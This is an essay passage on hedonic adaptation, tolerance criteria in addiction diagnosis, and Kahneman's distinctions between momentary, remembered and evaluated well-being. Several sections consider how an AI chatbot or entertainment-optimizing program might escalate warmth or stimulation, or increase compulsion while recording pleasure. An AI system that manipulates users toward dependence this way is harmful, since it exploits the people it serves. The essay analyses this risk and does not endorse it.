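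The results are evidence against simple escalation. People preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest one, so a program maximizing their ratings would not have chosen the warmest. By the end of the month, the ratings of warm and cold versions had moved closer together, so the program would also have had less to gain from warmth, even though the warm versions left people more interested in AI companionship. However, each person kept the same version throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a warmer one would have restored the enjoyment they had lost. To test that, researchers would have to let the program adjust its warmth to each day's rating and let people talk for as long as they liked.

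AI companies may already be making their chatbots warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was still less warm than the version people liked best, so companies could be moving towards a fixed level that users like best, as food companies do with sugar, without users having adapted.

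Using the warm versions for a month brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social life. After each conversation, they lifted people's mood slightly more than the cold versions did, but this effect also shrank.

### When people can talk as much as they like

Studies of ordinary chatbot use have the opposite weakness, because people choose how much they talk but researchers don't control the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice. Among 331 still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described companionship as part of that use rose from 173 to 217. They may not have used chatbots more overall, and the figures exclude everyone who had stopped. The paper also links sustained chatbot companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, but people whose social lives are shrinking may turn to chatbots for that reason.

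Earlier studies had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one by Croes and Antheunis, in which people had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. The participants gradually found it less attractive as company and told it less about themselves. In another study, regular users became more attached to their chatbot over five weeks but not more dependent on it.

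*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) includes personal accounts of chatbot use both growing and shrinking. One person first asked for a cookie recipe and came to rely on several chatbots for emotional support. Another used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse social situations and then no longer needed it for that, though they may have enjoyed the last conversation as much as the first.

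## Diagnostic criteria and escalation without a drug

Clinicians diagnose addictive disorders mostly by asking about lost control and harm. Some diagnostic criteria also include the need for a larger dose, but others don't. Talking to a chatbot every day for six months therefore doesn't make someone addicted to it, even if they enjoy it less than they did at first.

### What clinicians ask about

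American psychiatrists use DSM-5, a diagnostic manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013. DSM-5 doesn't include "addiction" as an official diagnosis, although clinicians may use the word for a severe substance use disorder, as Gordon and colleagues note. The table lists the 11 criteria for substance use disorder in the four groups given in *Sugar Addiction*.

| Group | Criteria |
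|---|---|
| Impaired control | Taking more, or for longer, than intended; failing to cut down; spending a lot of time on the drug; craving it |
| Social impairment | Failing in duties at work, school or home; continuing despite social problems; giving up other activities |
| Risky use | Using the drug in dangerous situations; continuing despite a physical or psychological problem it may have caused or worsened |
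| Pharmacological | Tolerance; withdrawal |

Two or three criteria within a year count as a mild disorder, four or five as moderate and six or more as severe, according to *DSM-5 Criteria for Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders*. The drug use must also cause significant distress or impairment. Someone could therefore have a severe disorder without ever needing a larger dose, and tolerance alone is not enough for a diagnosis. Two people with severe disorders might have just one criterion in common.

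DSM-5 also doesn't count tolerance or withdrawal towards a diagnosis when patients take drugs such as opioids as prescribed, under medical supervision. A cancer patient whose doctor keeps raising the dose of morphine can be highly tolerant without having an opioid use disorder.

Gambling disorder is the only condition not involving a drug that DSM-5 groups with drug disorders. A diagnosis requires at least four of nine criteria within a year. The criteria are needing to bet more money to get the desired excitement, becoming restless or irritable when cutting down, repeatedly failing to stop, being preoccupied with gambling, gambling when distressed, returning another day to win back losses, lying about the extent of the gambling, risking a relationship or job, and relying on others for money when desperate because of gambling.

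The tolerance criterion covers betting more money, but only when the gambler does so for a particular motive. Raising the stakes to recover a previous day's losses is chasing, which is a different criterion.

The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, defines gambling disorder by impaired control, giving gambling priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite harm (Ulisse, Albitar and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions*). It does not require tolerance or withdrawal. A person can meet the third criterion without escalating, by continuing to gamble at the same level despite harm.

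ICD-11 defines gaming disorder in the same way. The pattern normally has to last 12 months, and it must cause distress or significant impairment. Playing a lot isn't enough without the other features. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) cites a complaint by Floros and Mylona that the gambling criteria were carried over to gaming without clear justification. DSM-5 treats internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, but its proposed criteria do include tolerance, defined as a need to spend more and more time playing.

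### Griffiths's components and their critics

The British psychologist Mark Griffiths keeps tolerance in his components model, which he applies to drugs and behaviours alike. It has six components:

- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the earlier effect.
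- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when they stop or cut down.
- Conflict: it causes trouble with other people or within the person.
- Relapse: the person goes back to the old pattern after trying to change it.

A keen marathon runner could report all six. Running fills her thoughts and lifts her mood, and five kilometres no longer satisfies her. She is irritable when injured, argues with her partner about weekends, and starts training again too soon after promising to rest. Whether she has an addiction depends on how bad the arguments and injuries are, which a yes-or-no checklist can easily miss.

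Joël Billieux and colleagues objected in 2015 that people may spend more time on something for many reasons, especially at first, and that most of these have nothing to do with tolerance. *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?* summarizes the wider criticism that researchers have produced dozens of "new" addictions by applying drug criteria to everyday activities without checking that the criteria fit.

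Vladan Starcevic objects in particular to using tolerance as a criterion. He argues that tolerance and withdrawal may not be central even to several drug addictions, so they shouldn't be essential to behavioural ones. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria* reports that the developers of one questionnaire on compulsive internet use dropped tolerance because they found little evidence of it.

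In 2017 Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of behavioural addiction, which requires lasting behaviour that causes serious impairment or distress. According to *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, which uses this definition, a behaviour doesn't count as an addiction if another disorder explains it, if the person wilfully chose the activity that causes the impairment, if it is intense but does no serious harm, or if it is a way of coping.

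Defenders of the components model reply that critics have mostly shown "more hours" to be a poor definition of tolerance. Griffiths described heavy internet users who kept upgrading their computers, which a question about hours would miss. A symptom can also be a useful warning even if it isn't present in every case.

The exclusion for coping is the weakest part of the stricter definition. Many people drink to cope with distress, and they can still be alcoholics. The DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder even count gambling when distressed as a symptom. The critics have a better case for requiring impairment, because it separates the injured runner from someone who just runs a lot.

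Brain scans haven't settled the dispute. Musetti and colleagues cite a study that found a response to gaming cues in people with gaming disorder, but not in other people even after prolonged gaming. That suggests playing a lot doesn't produce the condition by itself. But in another study they cite, gamers who met the DSM-5 threshold didn't differ significantly from regular gamers in regional brain features or in communication between regions.

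### Do questions about tolerance find the people in trouble?

In gaming, reports of tolerance are often not much more common among people with serious problems than among people who merely play a lot, which is evidence against treating rising doses as a sign of addiction. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* describes early research on computer use in which answers about tolerance, euphoria and preoccupation grouped together as a measure of engagement, separate from answers about conflict.

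Some surveys now build this distinction into their scoring. *Gaming addiction, problematic gaming and engaged gaming* classifies gamers as addicted if they report all four of relapse, withdrawal, conflict and problems, and as only engaged if they report tolerance, salience and mood modification but at most one of those four. This scoring assumes that tolerance is harmless by itself, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

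Musetti's earlier research gives better evidence that heavy use can occur without psychological problems, and vice versa. In it, "passionate" gamers played for more than four hours a day but showed little psychological maladjustment, while "preoccupied" gamers had high levels of anxiety and depression although they didn't play excessively.

King, Herd and Delfabbro (2017), in *Tolerance in Internet gaming disorder*, asked 630 adults open-ended questions to find out what gamers mean by wanting more. None of them explicitly described needing more time. They wanted to finish a level, reach a higher rank, get a rare item or keep up with friends, and they spent more time playing as a result. Their standards also rose. One 19-year-old wrote, "The more I play the higher my expectation of myself becomes."

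King and colleagues suggest that gaming tolerance may consist of needing harder and more specific achievements to feel satisfied. This resembles Helson's moving standard, with the difficulty or status of achievements increasing instead of playing time. But gamers with and without internet gaming disorder gave similar accounts, so rising standards didn't distinguish the two groups. Only 20 participants met the criteria for the disorder, based on a questionnaire rather than a clinical interview. The researchers also didn't ask directly whether the same amount of play had become less satisfying.

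Gaming diagnoses are also often unstable. Musetti and colleagues cite a study in which 60.4% of diagnosed participants had a different diagnosis a year later, though many had mild cases. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* describes a five-year study of several behaviours in which excessive involvement was often temporary. Fewer people would stop if escalation usually caused further escalation.

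There is less evidence on gambling. King and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues, who found that pathological gamblers tended to raise their bets because of beliefs about winning, not to maintain their excitement. That undermines the wording of the DSM-5 criterion, which gives excitement as the motive. In 1993 Griffiths found that regular gamblers' heart rates fell more after play than those of occasional gamblers. He took this as a sign of tolerance, but calming down faster afterwards doesn't show that they were less excited during the game.

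Tolerance questions work better for pornography and sex. In *Withdrawal and tolerance as related to compulsive sexual behavior disorder*, Lewczuk, Wizła and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 Polish adults and analysed tolerance among the 1,277 who were sexually active at least monthly. People with this disorder have persistent difficulty controlling their sexual behaviour. The table shows how many people above and below the disorder's screening threshold agreed with each statement.

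| Statement | Above threshold (66 people) | Below threshold (1,211 people) |
|---|---|---|
| I need more stimulating sexual activities for the same arousal | 50.0% | 29.5% |
| I watch more extreme and diverse pornography because it is more stimulating | 40.9% | 14.5% |
| I spend more time on sexual activities than before | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| I need more and more new types of sexual behaviour for the same arousal or orgasm | 42.4% | 15.9% |
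| Sexual activity is often less satisfying than it used to be | 40.9% | 21.7% |

After Lewczuk and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people watched pornography, tolerance still predicted more severe symptoms of both the disorder and problematic pornography use, so heavier use doesn't explain the whole difference.

The statement about spending more time separated the groups better than the one about lower satisfaction, which is closest to fading pleasure. Most people above the threshold didn't report lower satisfaction. Rising use was therefore a better sign of trouble than falling pleasure, which is what we would expect if wanting mattered more than liking.

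The figures also show why escalation is a poor test for addiction. About 200 people said they watched more extreme pornography than before, but only 27 of them were above the threshold. Diagnosing addiction from escalation alone would be wrong about seven times in eight.

In *Problematic pornography use and novel patterns of escalating use*, Ince, Albertella and colleagues (2024) surveyed two groups of men who used pornography, 1,356 American and 944 British. Feeling a need for more and more pornography was the main statistical link between habits such as hours-long binges and difficulty controlling use. But each man answered only once, so the surveys can't show whether needing more leads to lost control or whether men who already feel out of control are more likely to describe their habits as a need.

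### Four cases

The table applies the main criteria to four cases, using the strength, amount or frequency of stimulation in place of dose. The last case is hypothetical.

| Case | Does the dose rise? | Craving | Lost control | Persistence despite harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stimulating rat | Usually not | Works hard for the current, but can't report craving | Unknown | Accepts some shocks or misses a meal |
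| Portenoy's patient | Yes, she turned up the current | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy slot player | Sometimes, in stakes or hours | Varies | Only if attempts to cut down fail | Only if play does damage |
| Contented person supplied by an optimizer | Yes, the supplier raises it | No | No | No |

The rat is often used to illustrate addiction, but its dose typically stays the same. Many of the diagnostic criteria, such as neglecting work or failing to cut down despite wanting to, also don't make sense for a rat. The rat does show strong motivation, sometimes despite harmful consequences.

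Portenoy's patient fits the criteria far better. Leaving tolerance aside, she would meet five of the 11 criteria if her electrode were a drug: spending a lot of time on it, failing to cut down, craving it, neglecting duties at home and continuing despite a physical problem. DSM-5 has no diagnosis for her case, because brain stimulation is neither a drug nor gambling. ICD-11 has a category for other disorders due to addictive behaviours, which might cover it.

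A slot player's betting records can't settle the diagnosis. One player might lose £100 a week, which he can afford, and stop when his wife asks. Another might lose the same amount but lie about it, borrow to cover it, fail to quit and keep returning to win it back. The second player meets four of the nine gambling criteria even if he has never raised his stake.

For the fourth case, suppose a program chooses someone's evening entertainment and makes it slightly more intense every week to keep their ratings high. They enjoy it, go to work, see their friends and rarely think about it during the day. At most one DSM-5 criterion applies, tolerance, and even that is uncertain. The program may be adding intensity because the person would have enjoyed stronger material more from the start, not because they now enjoy the old material less. Showing them something from the first week again would help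 settle this. If they enjoyed it as much as they did then, they haven't become tolerant.

A supplier can therefore escalate without the recipient becoming addicted. The nearest real example is opioids prescribed for pain. Robinson and Berridge report that under 4% of people prescribed them develop problematic use, a far smaller share than become addicted after trying heroin. The comparison is loose, because many of those patients presumably took the drug only briefly, and people who try heroin differ from them in other ways.

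### From supplied to addicted

The contented person's lack of craving is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who always has the next dose to hand has little occasion to crave it. They also can't have failed to stop if they have never tried. Musetti and colleagues describe the reverse problem with gamers whose government limits their playing time, which prevents them from playing for longer and longer and leaves their self-control untested. The researchers suggest finding out whether such people try to get around the restrictions. Switching off the contented person's entertainment for a few weeks would be a similar test. Someone who complained and then picked up a book would be in a very different state from someone who spent the night trying to turn it back on.

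Several changes could turn the first person into the second. The program might start delivering its best material unpredictably or with gaps in between, both of which increased wanting in the animal experiments with uncertain rewards and intermittent cocaine. It might also start maximizing hours watched instead of ratings, and so favour whatever the person finds hardest to stop watching. The person might begin asking for more than they had planned to watch. None of this would be a disorder until it caused distress or impairment, for example if they kept losing sleep and tried to cut down but couldn't.

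Unpleasant feelings after stopping would make the case more like addiction but wouldn't establish that it was one. Tolerance and withdrawal together meet the DSM-5's two-criterion minimum for a mild substance use disorder, but the diagnosis also requires significant distress or impairment. Weeks of misery might meet that requirement, though a few flat evenings probably wouldn't.

The hardest case is someone who gives up work and friends for the entertainment and remains perfectly happy. ICD-11 counts serious impairment even without distress, so a clinician could diagnose a disorder if the person had also lost control over their use. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues' definition would exclude this case from addiction if the person had wilfully chosen that life. Measuring their pleasure wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since they would report plenty of it whether or not they had a disorder.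 It would be more useful to wait until they had their own reason to stop for a month, such as caring for a sick parent, and see whether they could.

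## Momentary pleasure compared with remembered and evaluated well-being

A program that chooses someone's evening entertainment could optimize for the ratings they give while watching, their rating of the evening the next morning, or their yearly rating of how satisfied they are with their life. With either of the later ratings, it would learn to choose different entertainment and might not have to keep making it more intense.

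### Kinds of utility

Economists call the value of an outcome its utility. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates several meanings of the word. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, which corresponds to liking. Remembered utility is how a person later rates the whole experience. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, which overlaps with wanting but also covers calm choices. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over time, so an hour of a steady pleasure counts twice as much as half an hour of it.

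Kahneman and colleagues show that choices can mislead by imagining a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps every time, but he forgets by the next morning and is as likely to use that toaster as the other. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that total utility must be a sum over time if a few conditions hold, mainly that replacing any stretch of experience with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. The order of the feelings then makes no difference to the total, but the order of events still can, because it can change the feelings themselves. Someone who wins $1,000 and then $1 million will enjoy the two wins more than someone who gets them in reverse, because $1,000 is a letdown after a million. A fading pleasure likewise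 enters the sum at its faded level, so adaptation needs no separate correction. But the sum works only if a rating of 8 represents the same level of feeling in December as it did in January.

### Choosing more pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt but usually less. Half of the students did the longer trial first. The researchers then asked them which trial they would rather repeat.

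The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 chose it. Of the 21 whose pain fell by at least two points on a 15-level scale in the last half minute, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without continuous pain ratings, 24 of 37 students made the same choice. Most of the students could tell which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

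Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule: people judge an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted (duration neglect). In an earlier study, people judged a series of discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8 and 4. Under the rule, the final 4 lowers the remembered discomfort from 8 to 6, the average of 8 and 4.

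Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Patients' later ratings of their total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their worst and final ratings during the procedure, and 0.03 with its duration. Doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

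In a later trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors gave a randomly chosen half a longer procedure by leaving the tube in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what had come before. Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman published the results in 2003. Patients who had the longer procedure rated its unpleasantness 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others, and were slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy. The trial confirms the direction of the effect, but the half-point difference is modest.

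Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman found similar evidence for pleasure by showing people short films, such as views of a coral reef, in versions lasting about 45 seconds or two minutes. For pleasant films, the average of the peak and final ratings correlated 0.77 with later judgements of the whole film. When they controlled for that average, the film's length made almost no difference to those judgements.

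Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's later evaluations. So the peak-end average explains about a third of the variation in these evaluations. Duration had almost no effect. But a plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis also argued in 2016 that endings don't automatically get extra weight. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give peaks and endings special weight.

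### Optimizing for the memory

Suppose someone rates an evening's enjoyment once an hour, and the peak-end rule predicts their memory of it exactly. The table compares four invented evenings.

| Hourly ratings | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 28 | 10 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 38 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The steady evening has a higher total rating than the one that builds to a climax, but the person will remember the second evening more fondly. Adding up ratings assumes that each point on the scale is worth the same amount of pleasure. That assumption matters little here, because the steady evening gives less pleasure only if going from 8 to 10 is worth more than going from 4 to 8 and from 6 to 8 combined.

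A system that optimized memories would favour the crescendo. It would end the steady evening after four hours, because a fifth hour at 6 would be pleasant but spoil the ending. Even four hours would be unnecessary, since a single hour at 10 would leave an equally good memory. Preventing an unpleasant first hour would be unnecessary too, and the system would have a reason to arrange one if the contrast made the finale more enjoyable.

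A program designed to produce good memories can escalate more slowly than one designed to keep every hour pleasant, provided it delivers only brief peaks and doesn't make each one better than the last. In the subtraction model, where each hour raises a person's standard by a fifth of the pleasure it gives, the steady evening raises it by 6.4 in total, the crescendo by 5.6 and the single hour by 2. Suppose the standard starts at zero and doesn't change between evenings. After ten steady evenings, the first hour of the next one needs a dose of 72 to give a pleasure of 8. After ten single hours, a dose of 30 still gives a pleasure of 10.

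People may already optimize for memory when they choose for themselves. As Kahneman put it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, "basically, we maximize remembered utility, not the actual total utility". In a 2003 study of holidays by Derrick Wirtz and colleagues, the enjoyment people recalled predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip, while the enjoyment they reported during it did not. A travel company that learned from reviews and repeat bookings would therefore be optimizing for remembered enjoyment, even if it meant to maximize enjoyment during the trip.

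Some designers deliberately try to shape how users remember a product. The design site UX Tigers recommends planning products around peaks and endings, but warns that celebrating every trivial click makes the peaks stop standing out. This is a practitioner's opinion, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the idea that people adapt to peaks that come too often.

### The satisfaction treadmill

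A gain in pleasure could last without raising people's answers to yearly questions about life satisfaction, because their standard for a good life rises too. This effect is called the aspiration treadmill or the satisfaction treadmill. Kahneman (2008), in *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, credits the idea to discussions with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, who was convinced that people were happier in California than in most other places. Surveys showed that Californians weren't especially satisfied with their lives, but she argued that they enjoyed life more and had also come to expect more.

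Suppose, in an invented example, that someone's days average 7 out of 10 for pleasure, and their satisfaction depends on how far this exceeds the 5 they expect. If their expectation rises by a fifth of the gap each year, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.6 and then to about 1.3, even though their days stay just as pleasant. A program designed to maximize pleasure would not need to change anything in response, but one designed to keep satisfaction steady would have to make their days 0.4 points more pleasant every year, and would reach the top of the scale in less than eight years.

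The idea could also explain why life satisfaction had changed little over 50 years in prosperous countries where incomes had grown enormously. If it was right, advantages such as a high income should affect people's feelings during the day more than their life satisfaction. Kahneman's team tested this by asking people to reconstruct the previous day episode by episode and report how they had felt in each.

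*Living, and thinking about it* (Kahneman and Riis, 2005) reports that among 1,018 working women in Texas, income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment over the day. Teachers at good and bad schools also differed more in job satisfaction than in how they felt at work. The team had expected the opposite, and was so sure of its hypothesis that it first misread the teachers' data as confirming it. Kahneman wrote that he still found the hypothesis attractive but had to give it up.

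These results show that income didn't have large benefits for daily mood that satisfaction scores failed to capture. They don't rule out rising standards, because the team compared different people and didn't follow anyone's expectations over time. Kahneman also cites a Gallup poll of more than 130,000 people in 126 countries, in which life satisfaction correlated with the GDP of a person's country at over 0.40. If people judged their lives only by what they were used to, citizens of rich countries wouldn't rate theirs so much higher.

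In *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being* (2003), the economist Richard Easterlin argues that the gain from a higher income fades because people get used to their new standard of living and because other people's incomes rise too. He thinks health and marriage have lasting effects, so people who don't foresee the difference spend too much time earning money. The Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied more than a decade later, which counts against the claim that the benefits of money always fade completely.

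### Income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed about 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. People with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, across the whole range of incomes. They also reported having felt better the previous day, but only up to a household income of about $75,000 a year.

Matthew Killingsworth challenged that limit in 2021. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt right then, and collected about 1.7 million answers. Average happiness kept rising with income above $75,000, by roughly the same amount each time income doubled.

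The two researchers then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral collaborator, and published the result in 2023. They found a plateau only among roughly the least happy fifth of people, whose happiness stopped rising once income reached about $100,000. Among happier people it continued to rise, and in the happiest group it rose faster at high incomes. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions about feelings such as enjoyment. Most people said yes, so the answers couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

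The differences are small. People with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 were about five points apart on a 100-point scale. Income doubles about four times over that range, so each doubling corresponds to slightly more than one point. If the pattern continued, which nobody has shown, the next five points would require an income of about $4 million. A program that tried to raise happiness steadily through income would thus have to keep multiplying people's incomes even if nobody adapted. The studies can't show whether people adapt, because they mostly compare people with different incomes rather than following the same people after a raise.

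### Which kind of well-being should count

The strongest reason to count momentary experience is that people live through every moment, including those they forget. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) proposed measuring happiness over a period by adding up the happiness of each moment. Kahneman and Riis give the example of a music lover who listens happily to a symphony for half an hour until a scratch on the disc spoils the end. The listener may say that the scratch ruined the whole experience, but it ruined only the memory, since the pleasure had already happened.

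Memory may also make harmful habits look better than they are. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction. Someone who has an intense ten-minute high and feels mildly miserable for the rest of the day may give the high far more weight than its length warrants.

People make mistakes about the future too. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered basing economic policy on measured experience instead of stated preferences, because people underestimate how much they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

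People's ratings of their lives as a whole may partly reflect how people in their country talk about themselves. Kahneman and Riis compared 18 wealthy Western countries. Life satisfaction was higher in countries where people reported better health, with a correlation of 0.85, but reported health had no relation to life expectancy. The French described themselves as much less healthy than Americans did, yet lived three years longer. If they were equally gloomy about the rest of their lives, their low satisfaction would be weak evidence of how they felt from day to day.

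People care about more than how their moments feel. According to course notes from Pomona College, the pain of childbirth seems incidental to what a parent wants, which is to have a child. Someone can also prefer a difficult career to an easier one that would have been more fun, without misremembering either. A program that overrode that preference because the other life contained more pleasure would be imposing a view of what matters that isn't the person's own.

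It is also hard to decide where an experience begins and ends. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that the sum of moments is a good measure only if it captures everything relevant about how each moment feels, and if an episode's value doesn't depend on other episodes. Perhaps few episodes are independent in this way. A birth affects decades of later feelings, and even an evening's entertainment isn't independent if it makes the next evening duller. A cumulative optimizer would have to add up the whole period, because if it chose the best evening each time, it would act much like the myopic optimizer.

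Kahneman became less sure that well-being should be judged by momentary experience. With Riis, he withdrew his earlier view that people's evaluations were merely flawed measures of objective happiness, because evaluations guide decisions and people care deeply about the story of their lives. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want. He later said in interviews that most people seem to want satisfaction with their lives more than happiness. That is a good reason to respect their evaluations, but an hour of misery still harms someone who later forgets it.

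### What each target would escalate

A program that maximizes liking at each moment will choose the strongest stimulus that people still like, but a program that maximizes total pleasure can often do better by changing how people spend their time. The Texas women rated their enjoyment at 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 6 while socializing with friends, 2.97 while commuting alone and 2.15 while dealing with their boss. Those who slept very well averaged 4.05 over the day, while those who slept very badly averaged 2.80. A shorter commute or better sleep might add more pleasure than a more exciting film, although the women who slept well may have been happier for other reasons.

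A program that maximizes total momentary pleasure tends to provide it more often and for longer. Every pleasant hour adds to the total, so the program can raise it further by replacing any dull hours that remain, even if the person had planned to spend that time on something they valued more.

The behaviour of a program that optimizes momentary pleasure also depends on how it measures each moment. Kahneman and Riis suggest asking people whether they want their current situation to continue or end. That question works for anything from boredom to deep concentration, but it measures something closer to wanting than to liking. A gambler absorbed in a slot machine may want to continue, and so may a rat pressing for brain stimulation, which Shizgal treats as a source of instant utility. A program using this measure could therefore increase compulsion while recording an increase in pleasure.

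A program that maximizes how good people's memories are would mainly make peaks and endings more intense. Longer or more frequent use would contribute less to that goal, unless the program's owner also counted the number of good memories.

A program that maximizes life satisfaction gains less from intense stimulation, since a thrilling evening may hardly affect how people rate their lives once a year. It would be more likely to escalate people's income, status or achievement, especially if each success raised their expectations. But it could also avoid escalation by lowering their expectations or keeping them from finding out how much better their lives could be. In the toy example, someone whose days average 4 and who expects 2 is as satisfied as someone whose days average 7 and who expects 5.
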